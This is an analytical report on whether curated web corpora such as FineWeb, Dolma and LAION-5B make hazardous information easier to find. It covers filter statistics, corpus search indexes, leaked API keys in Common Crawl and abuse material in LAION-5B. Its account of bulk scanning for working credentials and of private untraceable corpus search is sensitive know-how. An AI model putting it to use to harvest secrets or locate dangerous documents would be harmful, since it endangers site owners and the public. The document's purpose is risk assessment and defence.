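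Common Crawl may have missed some of these PDFs, and it probably truncated many of the long ones. Most should still be on the sites where Ai2's crawler found them. Publishing them together probably makes them more convenient to use, because they are in one uniform, machine-readable collection instead of spread across many thousands of sites.

### Does curation concentrate hazardous text?

If filters favour serious technical writing, a curated corpus could be richer in dangerous material than the web. Readers can easily confuse the share of a corpus that is technical with the number of technical pages in it.

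In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 pages are technical. A filter keeps 5 of those and 99 of the other 990.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Technical pages | 10 | 5 |
| Other pages | 990 | 99 |
| Total | 1,000 | 104 |
| Technical share | 1% | 4.8% |

The share has nearly quintupled and the number has halved. In general:

share after ÷ share before = (fraction of technical pages kept) ÷ (fraction of all pages kept)

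In the example this is 0.5 ÷ 0.104, or 4.8. The share of technical pages rises whenever the filter keeps a larger fraction of them than of pages in general, even if it removes most of them. Because a filter only removes pages, it can't increase the number of technical ones.

Whether the share or the number of technical pages matters depends on how someone uses the corpus. A person with a search tool skips irrelevant pages whether or not curation has removed them, so removing them saves little effort. Curation would help a person who read pages at random, who would find a technical one every 21 pages instead of every 100, but nobody looks for dangerous information that way.

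That person mainly cares whether the right page is still there. If any of the ten technical pages would do, the five that remain are enough. If only one has the crucial detail, there is an even chance that the filter deleted it. Filtering therefore does the most to reduce access to information in rare documents, where a corpus could have made the most difference.

Deduplication removes extra copies but usually leaves at least one, so searchers lose little information and get shorter lists of results. Exact copies made up two thirds of Dolma 3's filtered pool, so a query that would have returned 30 pages might return 10 once they are removed. This saves searchers a modest amount of effort, but ordinary search engines also hide many duplicates.

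The share does matter to someone training a model, because a model learns from text roughly in proportion to how often it appears, while a human reader gains nothing from extra copies. If a curator repeated each of the five technical pages seven times, as Ai2 does with the best-rated pages in Dolma 3, those five pages would make up 26% of the training text.

In FineWeb-Edu, too, the share of text on health, medicine and biology rose while the amount very likely fell. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so the topic's share would have to rise more than elevenfold for all of FineWeb's text on it to be kept. The share rose by 1.8 percentage points, which is very unlikely to be an elevenfold increase. A person looking for one particular biology page would be more likely to find it in FineWeb, and more likely still in the raw crawl.

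### An audit of three million pages

The largest direct comparison of a raw crawl with curated corpora is *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Microsoft. The team sampled a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every page for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

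For each area, a page could be safe, "topical" or "toxic". Topical pages discuss the subject neutrally, as a news report or a health leaflet might. Toxic pages promote the harm or help people commit it. The table gives some of the results as percentages of each corpus's pages.

| Label and area | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, all areas | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Toxic, sexual | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
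| Toxic, self-inflicted harm | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Toxic, illegal activities | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Topical, all areas | 3.4 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| Topical, hate and violence | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Topical, illegal activities | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

FineWeb's overall toxic share is almost the same as Common Crawl's, but its filters removed one kind of harmful page and favoured another. Sexual pages fell from 2.2% to 0.9%, the expected effect of a blocklist of adult sites, while toxic pages on self-inflicted harm rose from 0.9% to 1.6%.

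The rows on illegal activities are the closest to hazardous knowledge. Mendu and colleagues classify guides to financial fraud as toxic and tutorials on "ethical hacking" (breaking into systems with permission) as topical. The toxic share is nearly the same in all three corpora, but the topical share is four times as high in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, which is probably the audit's best evidence for the concentration claim.

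The rise in hazardous topics is weaker evidence than it looks. Topical pages of every kind are more common in FineWeb, about three times as common overall, so most of the rise reflects a general shift towards serious discussion. Mendu and colleagues found more news, health and law in the curated corpora and more shopping sites in Common Crawl. Removing many shopping sites raises the share of everything else. Much of the topical material on crime is also news and policy debate, which gives no technical help.

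If the share of pages about illegal activities rises fourfold, their total number still falls when the filters keep less than a quarter of all pages. Dolma 3 kept one page in 26. FineWeb's curators used different steps, but unless they kept a far larger fraction, FineWeb has fewer pages about illegal activities than the crawls it came from.

With a million pages per corpus, chance variation is negligible, but GPT-4o makes mistakes when it labels pages. Judged against human labels, 77% of the pages it marked as toxic for illegal activities deserved the label, and it found 77% of those that did, though the test set had only 21 such pages. Mendu and colleagues report these accuracy figures for the toxic label, so the reliability of the topical percentages is harder to judge. A difference between 0.6% and 2.4% is probably meaningful here, but one between 0.8% and 0.9% is not.

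### Why toxicity is a poor guide to technical hazard

None of the five areas covers technical knowledge about biological or chemical weapons, which is typical of filters and audits of open corpora. They target offensive, abusive or explicit material, because a company that trains a chatbot doesn't want it to insult users.

A toxicity classifier is trained on the wording of comments, but the hazard of a text depends on what it would enable a reader to do. Dangerous technical writing, such as some methods sections in scientific journals, usually contains no slurs or threats, so Ai2's filter would give its sentences low scores and keep them. The filter would also delete an angry post even if its writer couldn't carry out the threats in it.

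The quality filters can make this worse because they select for complete sentences, orderly explanation and an educational tone, which a clear technical account is likely to have. So the pipeline as a whole tends to remove harmful text only when it is badly written, though the line-ending rule may cut some details from well-written text.

Mendu and colleagues' three-way scheme is much better for its own purpose than a toxic-or-safe label, because it stops a filter from deleting suicide-prevention advice over the words it contains. But it sorts pages largely by intent, and a dangerous method is just as useful when the page's author meant well. A page that explains such a method for defensive or educational reasons would count as topical, or even safe, and their approach is to preserve such pages.

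The Deep Ignorance project's filter, which targets biological threats rather than toxicity, flagged 8.42% of general documents and 9.36% of upsampled ones (those given extra weight in training), while Dolma's first toxicity filter tagged 1.01% of data. A low toxicity score therefore gives almost no indication of whether a document covers this subject. The figures don't show that 8% of a corpus is dangerous, since most flagged documents are presumably harmless biology.

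Curators could screen documents for hazardous content. For the PDFs in Dolma 3, Ai2 used one small language model to check the first page of each document for sensitive personal information and another to identify the type of document. It then dropped types not meant to be public, such as bank statements. This removed 4.9% of about 156 million documents. A similar process could flag papers that describe dangerous methods, although that is a much harder judgement than recognising a bank statement, and the main account of the pipeline in *Olmo 3* includes no such step.

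### Pages that have left the web

FineWeb covers crawls from 2013 to 2024. If its pages have disappeared at the rate Pew found for roughly the same years, about a quarter of its addresses no longer work, but their text remains in the corpus. The true figure could be lower, because spam sites and shops probably disappear sooner than the pages filters keep. Soldaini, Bhagia and colleagues acknowledge that the original documents in Dolma "may not persist over time" and expect the snapshots to stay fixed and available.

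How much a corpus preserves also depends on how its curators handle repeated captures of the same page. Suppose a site owner cut one dangerous paragraph from a long page in 2018. FineWeb may contain both the 2016 version with the paragraph and the 2020 version without it, both dated. For Dolma 3, Ai2 grouped near-identical documents and kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the older version would usually be removed. Ai2 chose this method to produce better training data, but as a result Dolma 3 reflects owners' later changes more often than FineWeb does.

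Corpora also keep some text that the archive lacks or hides. Someone who downloaded a FineWeb record before Common Crawl hid the page from its index still has the text and the name of the archive file it came from.

The clearer cases are texts from other sources, such as Ai2's PDFs. The 2024 version of Dolma also has 378 million Reddit posts and comments from 2005 to March 2023. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues left out those that authors or moderators had already deleted, but a post that its author deleted in 2024 is still in the corpus, as is code that its owner has since taken off GitHub.

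These numbers make persistence look like a broader problem for hazardous knowledge than it is. Most pages probably vanish because a site closes or moves, and few because someone judged them dangerous. The main concern is useful documents that have disappeared from the web and had no close substitute, and nobody has counted how many of those a corpus contains. They would also have had to pass the corpus's filters, which in Dolma 3 discarded 25 of every 26 pages.

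### What the curators say about risk

The projects' own statements are mainly about privacy, bias and offensive content. In the *FineWeb Datasheet*, Hugging Face concedes that "a significant number of documents" in the final corpus could still count as toxic or harmful, despite its blocklist. It also lists savings on data curation, "both in time and in compute", as a benefit of publication. Supporters of the aggregation claim would see the same savings as the danger. Hugging Face had model developers in mind, and they save the most because few others need trillions of clean tokens.

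Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues come closest to the aggregation claim. In their ethics discussion, they write that a corpus may create risk by "facilitating access to information that is present in the corpus", or by helping people train harmful models. They accept that public text can become easier to reach, but the passage is about harm to individuals, such as the exposure of personal details, and the precautions that follow are masking, toxicity filters and a way to request removal. They also acknowledge that Dolma is too large to inspect in full, so although tools can examine parts of it, Ai2 can't vouch for every document.

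Ai2's licences give some further evidence of how it judged the risk. It first released Dolma as a "medium-risk artifact" under its own ImpACT licence. The access form asked for a contact email and a description of the intended use. Users could not pass on the corpus unchanged, and anyone who made a derivative had to submit and publish a report on the derivative's likely impact.

On 15 April 2024 Ai2 replaced these terms with ODC-By, an open licence that lets anyone copy, alter and redistribute the corpus if they credit the source. Ai2 explained in *Making a switch* (2024) that researchers had used Dolma in ways it hadn't expected, such as trying to predict which data closed models were trained on, training multilingual models and testing more efficient training methods. Feedback from researchers had persuaded Ai2 that such work needed a more flexible licence. Ai2 said it had removed personal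 information and hateful content as a precaution, and added that "the technology is not perfect".

These reasons all concern usefulness. Ai2 didn't say it had reassessed the danger and found it lower, and the original label doesn't show that it had found dangerous technical documents in the corpus. The change suggests that Ai2 thought the restrictions hindered legitimate users more than they improved safety. That may well be right, since a form that asks about intended use would hardly stop someone determined to lie.

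The new licence did make documents harder to withdraw. Under the old terms, only Ai2 could lawfully host an unchanged copy, so when it removed a document, the document was gone from the only authorised source. Now anyone may run a mirror, and Ai2's removals don't reach those copies.

Ai2 has kept its terms open since then. It offers the Dolma 3 pool under ODC-By for "research and educational use" and links to its responsible use guidelines. *Introducing Olmicro* describes five more fully open models, which Ai2 released with their training data on 30 November 2026. The smallest takes about a day to train on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips.

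## Full-text search of a downloaded corpus: the FineWeb-2 index

Curators publish corpora as large compressed files, which training software reads from start to finish. Looking something up this way is slow. One FineWeb crawl takes up 363 GB, so a drive that reads 500 MB a second needs about 12 minutes for each query. To search a corpus the way people search the web, somebody has to build an index first.

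### How an index finds and ranks pages

An inverted index works like the index at the back of a book. Software goes through every page once and records, for each word, which pages contain it and where. Suppose a corpus has three pages:

- Page 1: "The pump leaks."
- Page 2: "Replace the pump seal."
- Page 3: "Seals swim in cold water."

The index entry for "pump" lists pages 1 and 2. The software usually reduces words to their stems, so "seals" counts as "seal", and the entry for "seal" lists pages 2 and 3. When someone searches for both words, the software compares the two lists and finds page 2 without scanning any text. A search for "seal" alone also returns page 3, which is about the animals.

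The software then ranks the matching pages, usually with a formula called BM25. It gives the page a score for each word in the query and adds the scores up. For a page of average length, with the standard settings, the score for one word is:

score = rarity × 2.2n ÷ (n + 1.2)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs on the page. One occurrence multiplies the rarity by 1 and ten multiply it by 1.96, but the multiplier can't exceed 2.2, so repeating a word raises a page's score only a little. Longer pages score somewhat lower for the same n.

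A word's rarity is roughly the natural logarithm of the total number of pages divided by the number of pages that contain it. In a collection of 180 million pages, a word found on 1.8 million of them has a rarity of 4.6, and a word found on 180 has a rarity of 13.8. One rare technical term therefore counts as much as three common words. Someone who searches with the specialists' term for something will get much better results than someone who describes it in everyday language.

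### The Swiss project

Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, used the search software Elasticsearch to index part of the training data for a Swiss language model. The text, about 1.5 TB, came from FineWeb-2, the multilingual counterpart of FineWeb, and was in German, French, Italian and a little Swiss German. They wanted to look for harmful content in whole corpora because earlier studies had only examined samples.

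The indexing method was first tuned on a single 363 GB English crawl from FineWeb. The fastest run took 31,094 seconds (about 8.6 hours) on eight processors and used at most 3.76 GB of memory. The finished index took up 604 GB, more than the compressed files it was built from.

A good laptop has that much memory and processing power, but the project ran on a national supercomputer with very fast storage, and a home machine would probably take longer. If each of FineWeb's 96 crawls took as much time and disk space as this one, indexing them all would take about 34 days and 58 TB. A corpus adds most to the live web when someone wants a page that vanished years ago, but that person may not know which crawl contains the page and might have to index many of them.

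Searching is quick once the index exists. The table gives average times in seconds for three of the query types that Altemir Marinas and colleagues measured.

| Kind of search | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the words | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Exact phrase | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Fuzzy (allows misspellings) | 3.46 | 2.06 | 1.18 |

According to the abstract, all searches took under 2 seconds, but the German and French fuzzy searches took longer. The error makes no practical difference, because a three-second wait won't deter anyone willing to spend a night building an index.

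In a follow-up published the same year, *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens used to train Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. They call the result "effectively an offline, curated, open web search engine", which is close to what supporters of the aggregation claim fear. The work took less than 0.1% of the computing used to train Apertus. That is a small amount of computing for a laboratory, but a single node of the supercomputer would have needed 7,741 hours, or more than ten months, to do it all, including the trial runs.

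A determined amateur could build a private search engine over one crawl, but building one over a whole modern corpus takes the resources of a small institution. The resources needed for both will fall. In 2023, *What's In My Big Data?* still described indexing such corpora as taking a few days and keeping the index running as expensive.

### A search for a false claim

Altemir Marinas and colleagues also indexed the looser version of FineWeb-Edu and searched it for "vaccines cause autism", a well-known piece of misinformation. The first result was a parenting site that cites clear evidence against the claim, and the second criticised the way the claim's supporters argue. The third presented vaccines as a plausible cause, and the fourth called the belief wrong and damaging. The four scores ranged from 25.44 to 25.30, a difference of about half a percent.

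The top result of a phrase search was a page claiming that Japanese data proved the link. Below it were a blog that said there was no link and a report of a court ruling that found no evidence for the claim.

BM25 can't separate these pages because a rebuttal repeats the claim it rebuts. The index may even lack the word "not", since indexes often omit very common words to save space and Elasticsearch's default English list of such words includes it. All of these pages had passed a filter for educational value, so the curation didn't remove the false ones either.

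A person searching for a technical method would have the same problem. A page with a crucial mistake matches the query as closely as a correct page does. Commercial search engines have some help with this that a home-made index of the text lacks, such as data on which sites link to a page and which results earlier users clicked on.

### Private search compared with a search engine

A commercial search engine has better coverage in most respects. It includes pages that Common Crawl never fetched, and it is particularly good at finding PDFs. It is also up to date, whereas the FineWeb crawl in the Swiss test dates from December 2024. The crawl's age matters less for a chemical method, which doesn't go out of date, than for a flaw in a computer system, which the owners may have fixed since then. The private index does better on pages that have changed or disappeared, if the indexed crawl captured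 the earlier version.

Searching a downloaded corpus can return results nearly as relevant as those from commercial search, at least when software does the searching. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) describes a free search service over the same FineWeb crawl and over ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages. The service represents the meaning of each page and each query as a list of 1,024 numbers and looks for pages whose numbers are close to the query's, so a user can find a page about pump seals without using either word. AI systems that wrote research reports with this service did about as well as with commercial search, and it answered faster, in under half a second.

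*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) describes a similar comparison, in which a Llama model answered test questions with help from either a search engine or a private store of text. The private store was never meaningfully worse. Both studies used questions on well-covered subjects, which many pages could answer. Ning and colleagues chose questions from Bing's logs that had led people to click on several documents. Neither study tested how well private search finds a single obscure page, which is the case that matters most here.

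Logging is the clearest difference. A commercial search company can record each query with the user's account or network address, and the police can ask for those records. When someone searches a local copy, the company that hosts the corpus may know that they downloaded it, as thousands of others do, but nobody else knows what they looked for. Online services fall in between. Ning and colleagues' service records queries only if users agree, and they publish the code so that people can run it themselves. The lack of records protects honest researchers and removes a possible warning sign. However, some ordinary search engines also promise not to keep records, and tools such as Tor hide a searcher's address, which reduces the advantage to an attacker.

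Search engines also remove some results, for legal and other reasons, but a local index still lists those pages if the corpus contains them. An index can also list every match, whereas a search engine shows the results it ranks highest. Elasticsearch normally stops counting at 10,000 hits, though a user can change this setting. The average counts that Altemir Marinas and colleagues report are all below that limit, so some of them are probably too low. A complete list is of little use to someone who wants one good explanation, but it is very useful for collecting many small items of the same kind, such as passwords.

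### Infini-gram and OLMoTrace

People who don't want to build an index can use one that researchers have put online. *The ROOTS Search Tool* (Piktus, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) opened the whole 1.6 TB training corpus of the BLOOM model to public search. It was then the largest corpus that outsiders could examine this way, but later tools cover far more text.

*Infini-gram* (2024) uses a suffix array instead of an inverted index. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the software compares it with the text at the middle of the list, keeps the half that could contain it, and repeats. This takes about 42 steps for the 3 trillion tokens of Dolma, because halving 3 trillion 42 times leaves less than one. Searches are very fast, but the index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 21 TB for Dolma.

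Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, compressed the text and its index together to 44% of the original text's size. They indexed 45.6 TB of text, including three complete Common Crawl crawls from early 2025, in 50 days on one large machine, and put a free search page online. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl would take 1,200 machine-days.

This weakens the argument that curation is what makes web text searchable. Common Crawl's own index covers only web addresses, but Xu and colleagues let anyone search the uncleaned text of raw crawls. For someone with a search tool, a curated corpus from the same crawls adds hardly anything to that.

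Infini-gram mini, however, finds only exact, case-sensitive matches, and it can't efficiently search for pages that contain two separate phrases. It suits someone who wants to find the source of a sentence they already have, but an ordinary search engine would be better for someone who has only a topic.

OLMoTrace, the Ai2 tool that gave Willison those irrelevant matches, starts with a model's answer and finds every stretch of it that appears word for word in the training data (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It keeps the longest and most unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and fetches up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and the answer together as the query. For a typical answer of about 450 tokens, the search through 3.2 billion documents takes 4.5 seconds.

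In principle, a beginner can search this way without knowing the right words. They ask a question in everyday language, the model replies in the specialists' vocabulary, and OLMoTrace uses that vocabulary to find documents, often with the address of the original page. In practice, many of the results are irrelevant. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o grade them, it rated 63% of the top documents as relevant, and 55% of the top five. Small changes in wording also break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, when the variables in a piece of code had been renamed, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source of longer snippets.

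Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the tool could make problematic training data "more easily exposed", and mention copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content. They don't discuss hazardous technical knowledge. A beginner looking for that would probably do better with an AI assistant that searches the live web.

### Whether labels save more effort than the download

Some corpora come with labels that sort the pages by subject and type. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) introduced WebOrganizer in *Organize the Web*. It gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as tutorial or academic writing. They had a large Llama model label sample pages, trained two small classifiers to imitate it, and used these to label a corpus of 200 billion tokens, which they published. They kept the categories broad to give people an overview of a corpus. Mathematics falls under science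 and technology, and a single industrial topic covers manufacturing, mining, farming and utilities. Labels this broad, like the topic folders in Dolma 3, do little to narrow a search.

Essential-Web, a corpus of 23.6 billion pages, has much finer labels. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) reports that the company Essential AI labeled every page in 12 categories. The subject labels follow a library classification with three levels, for example science, then mathematics, then algebra. Other labels describe the type of document, the education a reader needs, the depth of reasoning and the technical correctness. Essential AI says the labels turn curation into "a search problem that anyone can solve". A filter that selects a chemistry corpus takes under 15 minutes to write, whereas the usual method is to train a classifier and run it over hundreds of millions of pages.

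The mathematics label did well in the company's test. It caught 97.6% of the pages from a list of known mathematics sites while keeping only 0.52% of the corpus, though that is still about 120 million of 23.6 billion pages. The listed sites are plainly about mathematics, so the label may miss more of the mathematics pages on other sites.

The labels get less reliable as they get narrower. Essential AI compared its classifier's labels with those of two larger models, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier scored about 0.8 on the second level of subjects and about 0.6 on the third. The label for technical correctness sounds the most worrying, because a novice can't judge correctness. It scored about 0.7, but this measures agreement with other models, and no expert checked whether the methods on those pages would work.

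Labels help most when the searcher's words are ambiguous. If 10,000 pages match a query, 200 of them are on the right subject, and a label keeps 98% of those and 5% of the others, the searcher has 686 pages left to look through. With a rare technical term that matches only 30 pages in the whole corpus, the label saves almost no reading. The benefit therefore goes mainly to people who don't know the vocabulary, and they could often get much of it by adding another word to the query. For example, adding "pump" to a search for "seal" removes most of the pages about the animal.

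They could also make the labels themselves, because Essential AI's classifier is public too. It labels about 70 pages a second on one graphics processor, so labelling 10,000 search results would take less than two and a half minutes. Labelling all of Essential-Web took far longer, about 90,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $180,000 at $2 an hour. Publishing the labels therefore does little to help someone who already has an index and a short list of results.

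Full-text search therefore matters more than labels for finding one document, and a downloaded corpus saves no effort until somebody indexes it. Labels matter more than search for a person who wants everything on a subject, perhaps to train a model, because they reduce both the work of selection and the amount of text to store. Essential AI's medical selection, for example, has 433 billion tokens, under 2% of the corpus, and the filter that produced it needed no medical training data. Labels aren't strictly necessary even for collecting text in bulk. *Unearthing Large Scale Domain-Specific Knowledge from Public Corpora* (2024) describes gathering text on chosen subjects with keyword searches over Common Crawl pages from 2016 to 2023, which had no such labels.

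### What the same tools do for defenders

Most of the people who built these tools wanted to find problems in training data, and a full index can find documents that a sample would probably miss. If a corpus of 10 billion pages contains 50 dangerous documents, a random sample of a million pages, the size that Mendu and colleagues took from each corpus, has about a 0.5% chance of including even one of them. An auditor with a full index can find all 50 by thinking of the right queries.

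In their follow-up, Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus data for slurs and obscenities in several languages and for a short list of terms connected with chemical weapons. The great majority of the chemical hits were for common substances with ordinary uses, so the raw count is almost useless as a measure of danger. The rarer terms were more informative, and they appeared often enough outside English that the researchers concluded filters must cover other languages too. They report how many documents contain each term, but not how many of those documents were dangerous or whether anyone removed them.

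They also argue that cleaning the training data is the only reliable protection for open-weight models, since users can remove safeguards that developers add later. This is a strong reason for curators to search a corpus before publishing it, but they can use a private index. The reason to let outsiders search is that curators may miss things or have no incentive to look. The contamination results support this argument. Xu and colleagues found 27.7% of a sample of questions from MMLU, one of the most widely used tests of language models, in DCLM-baseline, a curated corpus that many developers train on.

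Withholding a corpus hinders auditors more than most attackers. An auditor who wants to know what a model learned from has no substitute for the training data, while an attacker can look for a document in other ways, including with any ordinary search engine. If the corpus is published, attackers can run the same queries as auditors, and their task is easier because they need only one good document, while an auditor has to find all of them.

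Some checks can be run without access to the documents. Xu and colleagues' contamination test only checks whether each 50-character piece of a test question occurs in the corpus, so a public service could return the result as a number without showing any text.

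## Passwords in Common Crawl and illegal images in LAION-5B

Researchers have searched bulk data from Common Crawl and found working passwords in one case and links to images of child sexual abuse in the other. This material was open to anyone, but almost nobody would have come across it. Neither case concerns knowledge about weapons, but both are relevant to the aggregation claim because the material was scattered across billions of pages until somebody processed them together.

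### Nearly 12,000 working keys

An API key is a kind of password that one computer system uses to identify itself to another, for example when a shop's website sends its newsletter through Mailchimp. Developers sometimes leave these keys in the code of a public page, where anyone who inspects the code can read them. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers found an Amazon key in code on GitHub in 2016 and used it to reach private data on 57 million Uber users.

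Truffle Security, the company that makes TruffleHog, an open-source program that scans for leaked keys and passwords, ran it on Common Crawl's December 2024 crawl, which held 2.67 billion pages in 400 TB of compressed files. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 ‘Live’ API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, reports that 11,908 of the keys and passwords it found still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about one in 970. About 63% of them were on more than one page, and one key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains.

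A person reading one page a minute would need about 5,000 years to read that crawl. Truffle Security used 20 servers, each of which downloaded and scanned the crawl's 90,000 files one at a time, with the files divided among them. A criminal group could probably afford to do the same.

### Why a scan differs from a search

Many companies issue keys in a fixed format. One company's keys might all consist of "pump-" and 20 digits, for example. Given only that format, a scanner can check all the text in the archive and list every match. Search engine users have to supply the words, and they can't type in a key they don't know. Search engines also mostly index the text that readers see, not the code behind it. The full-text indexes that researchers have built for corpora have much the same limits.

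TruffleHog then tests each candidate by checking whether the company's service accepts it. Demir and colleagues ran the same program on recorded visits to about 10 million websites in September 2025 and tested keys for 14 services. About 2 million strings matched the patterns, but only 1,748 worked. The table shows four of the services.

| Service | Strings that fitted | Working keys | Share that worked |
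|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 219 | 186 | 85% |
| Stripe | 654 | 277 | 42% |
| Amazon Web Services | 1,515 | 283 | 19% |
| GitHub | 1.9 million | 119 | under 0.1% |

Telegram's key format is hard to mistake for anything else, but the pattern for GitHub keys, 40 characters using only digits and the letters a to f, also matches tracking codes that are common on ordinary web pages.

A scan finds the keys, recognises them and checks them with almost no human effort, and whoever runs it can use them immediately. A dangerous technical method has no fixed format, and no server can confirm that it works, so someone looking for one has to rely on search terms and their own judgement. The Truffle Security scan is therefore strong evidence that bulk data exposes passwords, but it provides little evidence about hazardous knowledge in biology or chemistry.

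Truffle Security also scanned a raw archive rather than a curated corpus. Leon's title refers to DeepSeek's training data, but the scan covered whole web pages, including their code. Extracting the readable text, as curators usually do, would remove most keys of this kind. A corpus like FineWeb therefore probably exposes far fewer credentials than the crawls it came from.

It is harder to tell whether the archive exposed more than the live web did. The SANS Internet Storm Center, a security organisation, pointed out in a podcast that search engines such as Google had long made some leaked keys easy to find, but that Common Crawl also keeps old pages. Truffle Security scanned only one recent crawl, so old pages contributed little to its result. They could still help an attacker, because a developer who deletes a key from a page without cancelling it leaves a working copy in the archive. Demir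 and colleagues found that keys stayed on websites for 12 months on average.

They also criticise the Common Crawl scan. It missed most of the keys that load only when a browser runs a page's scripts, so someone who visits the same sites with a real browser would find more. It also counted some keys that companies intend to be public, so the total of 11,908 probably overstates the danger.

### What happened to the keys

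Truffle Security contacted the companies whose customers had leaked the most keys and helped them cancel or replace several thousand, because it couldn't realistically explain the problem to some 12,000 website owners, many of whom wouldn't have known what a key was. Demir and colleagues wrote to owners directly, at 9,746 email addresses, and about half of the exposed keys were gone within two weeks.

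Leon doesn't blame Common Crawl, which has no control over what developers put on their pages, and thinks it shouldn't have to remove such secrets from its archive. Removal would be difficult anyway, because a key can become sensitive after it is published. For over a decade, Google told developers that certain keys, such as those for Google Maps, weren't secret and could appear in a page's code. After Google launched its Gemini AI service, some of these keys also gave access to private files. In the later *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports finding 2,863 such keys in the November 2025 crawl, including some of Google's own.

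Google first replied that this was intended behaviour. It reversed this position after seeing examples from its own websites, asked for the full list and began blocking the keys from accessing Gemini. At least one of Google's own keys had been on a public page since before Gemini existed. A curator filtering secrets out of a crawl from that time would have had no reason to remove that key, because it was still harmless.

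### LAION-5B and the "only links" defence

The second case is LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion image links with captions. The German non-profit LAION selected them from Common Crawl and published the list in 2022. Users ran software that fetched each image from its original site. Developers used parts of the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion.

LAION had already been warned about its data in *Multimodal datasets*, in which Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) reported finding pornography and images of sexual violence in LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller dataset. They argued that collecting such data had become far cheaper than cleaning it. LAION estimated that every $5,000 would add at least a billion images, while careful filtering needs specialised software and people who can tolerate viewing the results.

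*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), published by the Stanford Internet Observatory in December 2023, reports many hundreds of known instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in LAION-5B. The investigators mainly compared digital fingerprints of the images with child-protection organisations' records, and didn't view the images themselves. They reported the links to organisations in the United States and Canada so that the images could be taken down, according to the Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*. PBS put the number of suspected images at more than 3,200. There were 1,008 confirmed or likely cases with working links, about one in every 5.8 million entries.

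LAION (2023) answered that its datasets "offer only links to content on the public web, with no images". This distinction has some practical value, because when a website deletes an image, anyone who downloads the dataset afterwards can't get the image from that link. Curators of text corpora can't use this defence, because they publish the text itself.

But the dataset was a list of links, so it was of little use for training until someone downloaded the images. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded all of them had illegal material, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it.

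Such images made up one entry in 5.8 million, so the list was a poor guide for anyone seeking them. Stanford was more concerned about image generators trained on the material, which can produce realistic new abuse images. The harm came mainly through training, and curators publish text corpora for that same purpose.

### The withdrawal and the cleaned version

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its report, and urged everyone with a copy to delete or clean it. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from the press only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known of them for weeks or months. Truffle Security, by comparison, gave Google 90 days before publishing.

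The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared on 30 August 2024. British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million fingerprints of known images and links, and Thiel supplied more (LAION, 2024). LAION compared these with fingerprints of its own data, which let it find and remove 2,236 links, including Stanford's 1,008, without opening any of them. It estimates that most of the others were already dead. About 5.5 billion entries remain, in two versions, and users must state their affiliation and agree to research terms to get either. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel commended LAION for significant improvements.

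LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, but that holds only for material its partners already knew about. Fingerprint lists can't be used to detect an image that nobody has reported, and Thiel's investigation had found many new candidates that outside organisations later verified.

Publishing a corrected dataset can also reveal what was removed, because anyone with both versions can compare them. Along with the illegal links, LAION removed tens of millions of other entries that its filters had flagged as suspicious, and it points out that the illegal links are hidden among these in any comparison. If a curator deleted only 50 dangerous documents from a text corpus, comparing the two versions would produce a list of exactly those documents.

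### CommonPool and the meaning of "publicly available"

DataComp CommonPool, an even larger dataset of the same kind, came out in April 2023 and contains 12.8 billion image links and captions from Common Crawl. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the laboratory trial) downloaded a random 0.1% of it and looked for personal information. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences and birth certificates, some of them children's, and 168 résumés that they could match to real people online. That suggests the full dataset has between 136,000 and 200,000 such résumés, and they quote the lower figure.

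CommonPool's curators ran face-detection software so that the download program could blur people's faces. In a sample of 100,000 images, Hong and colleagues found 854 that contained human faces but in which the software had detected none, which implies at least 100 million such images in the whole dataset. Most of these faces were small and of low quality. The dataset also includes the position of every face the software did find, so users can switch off the blurring and use those positions to extract the faces.

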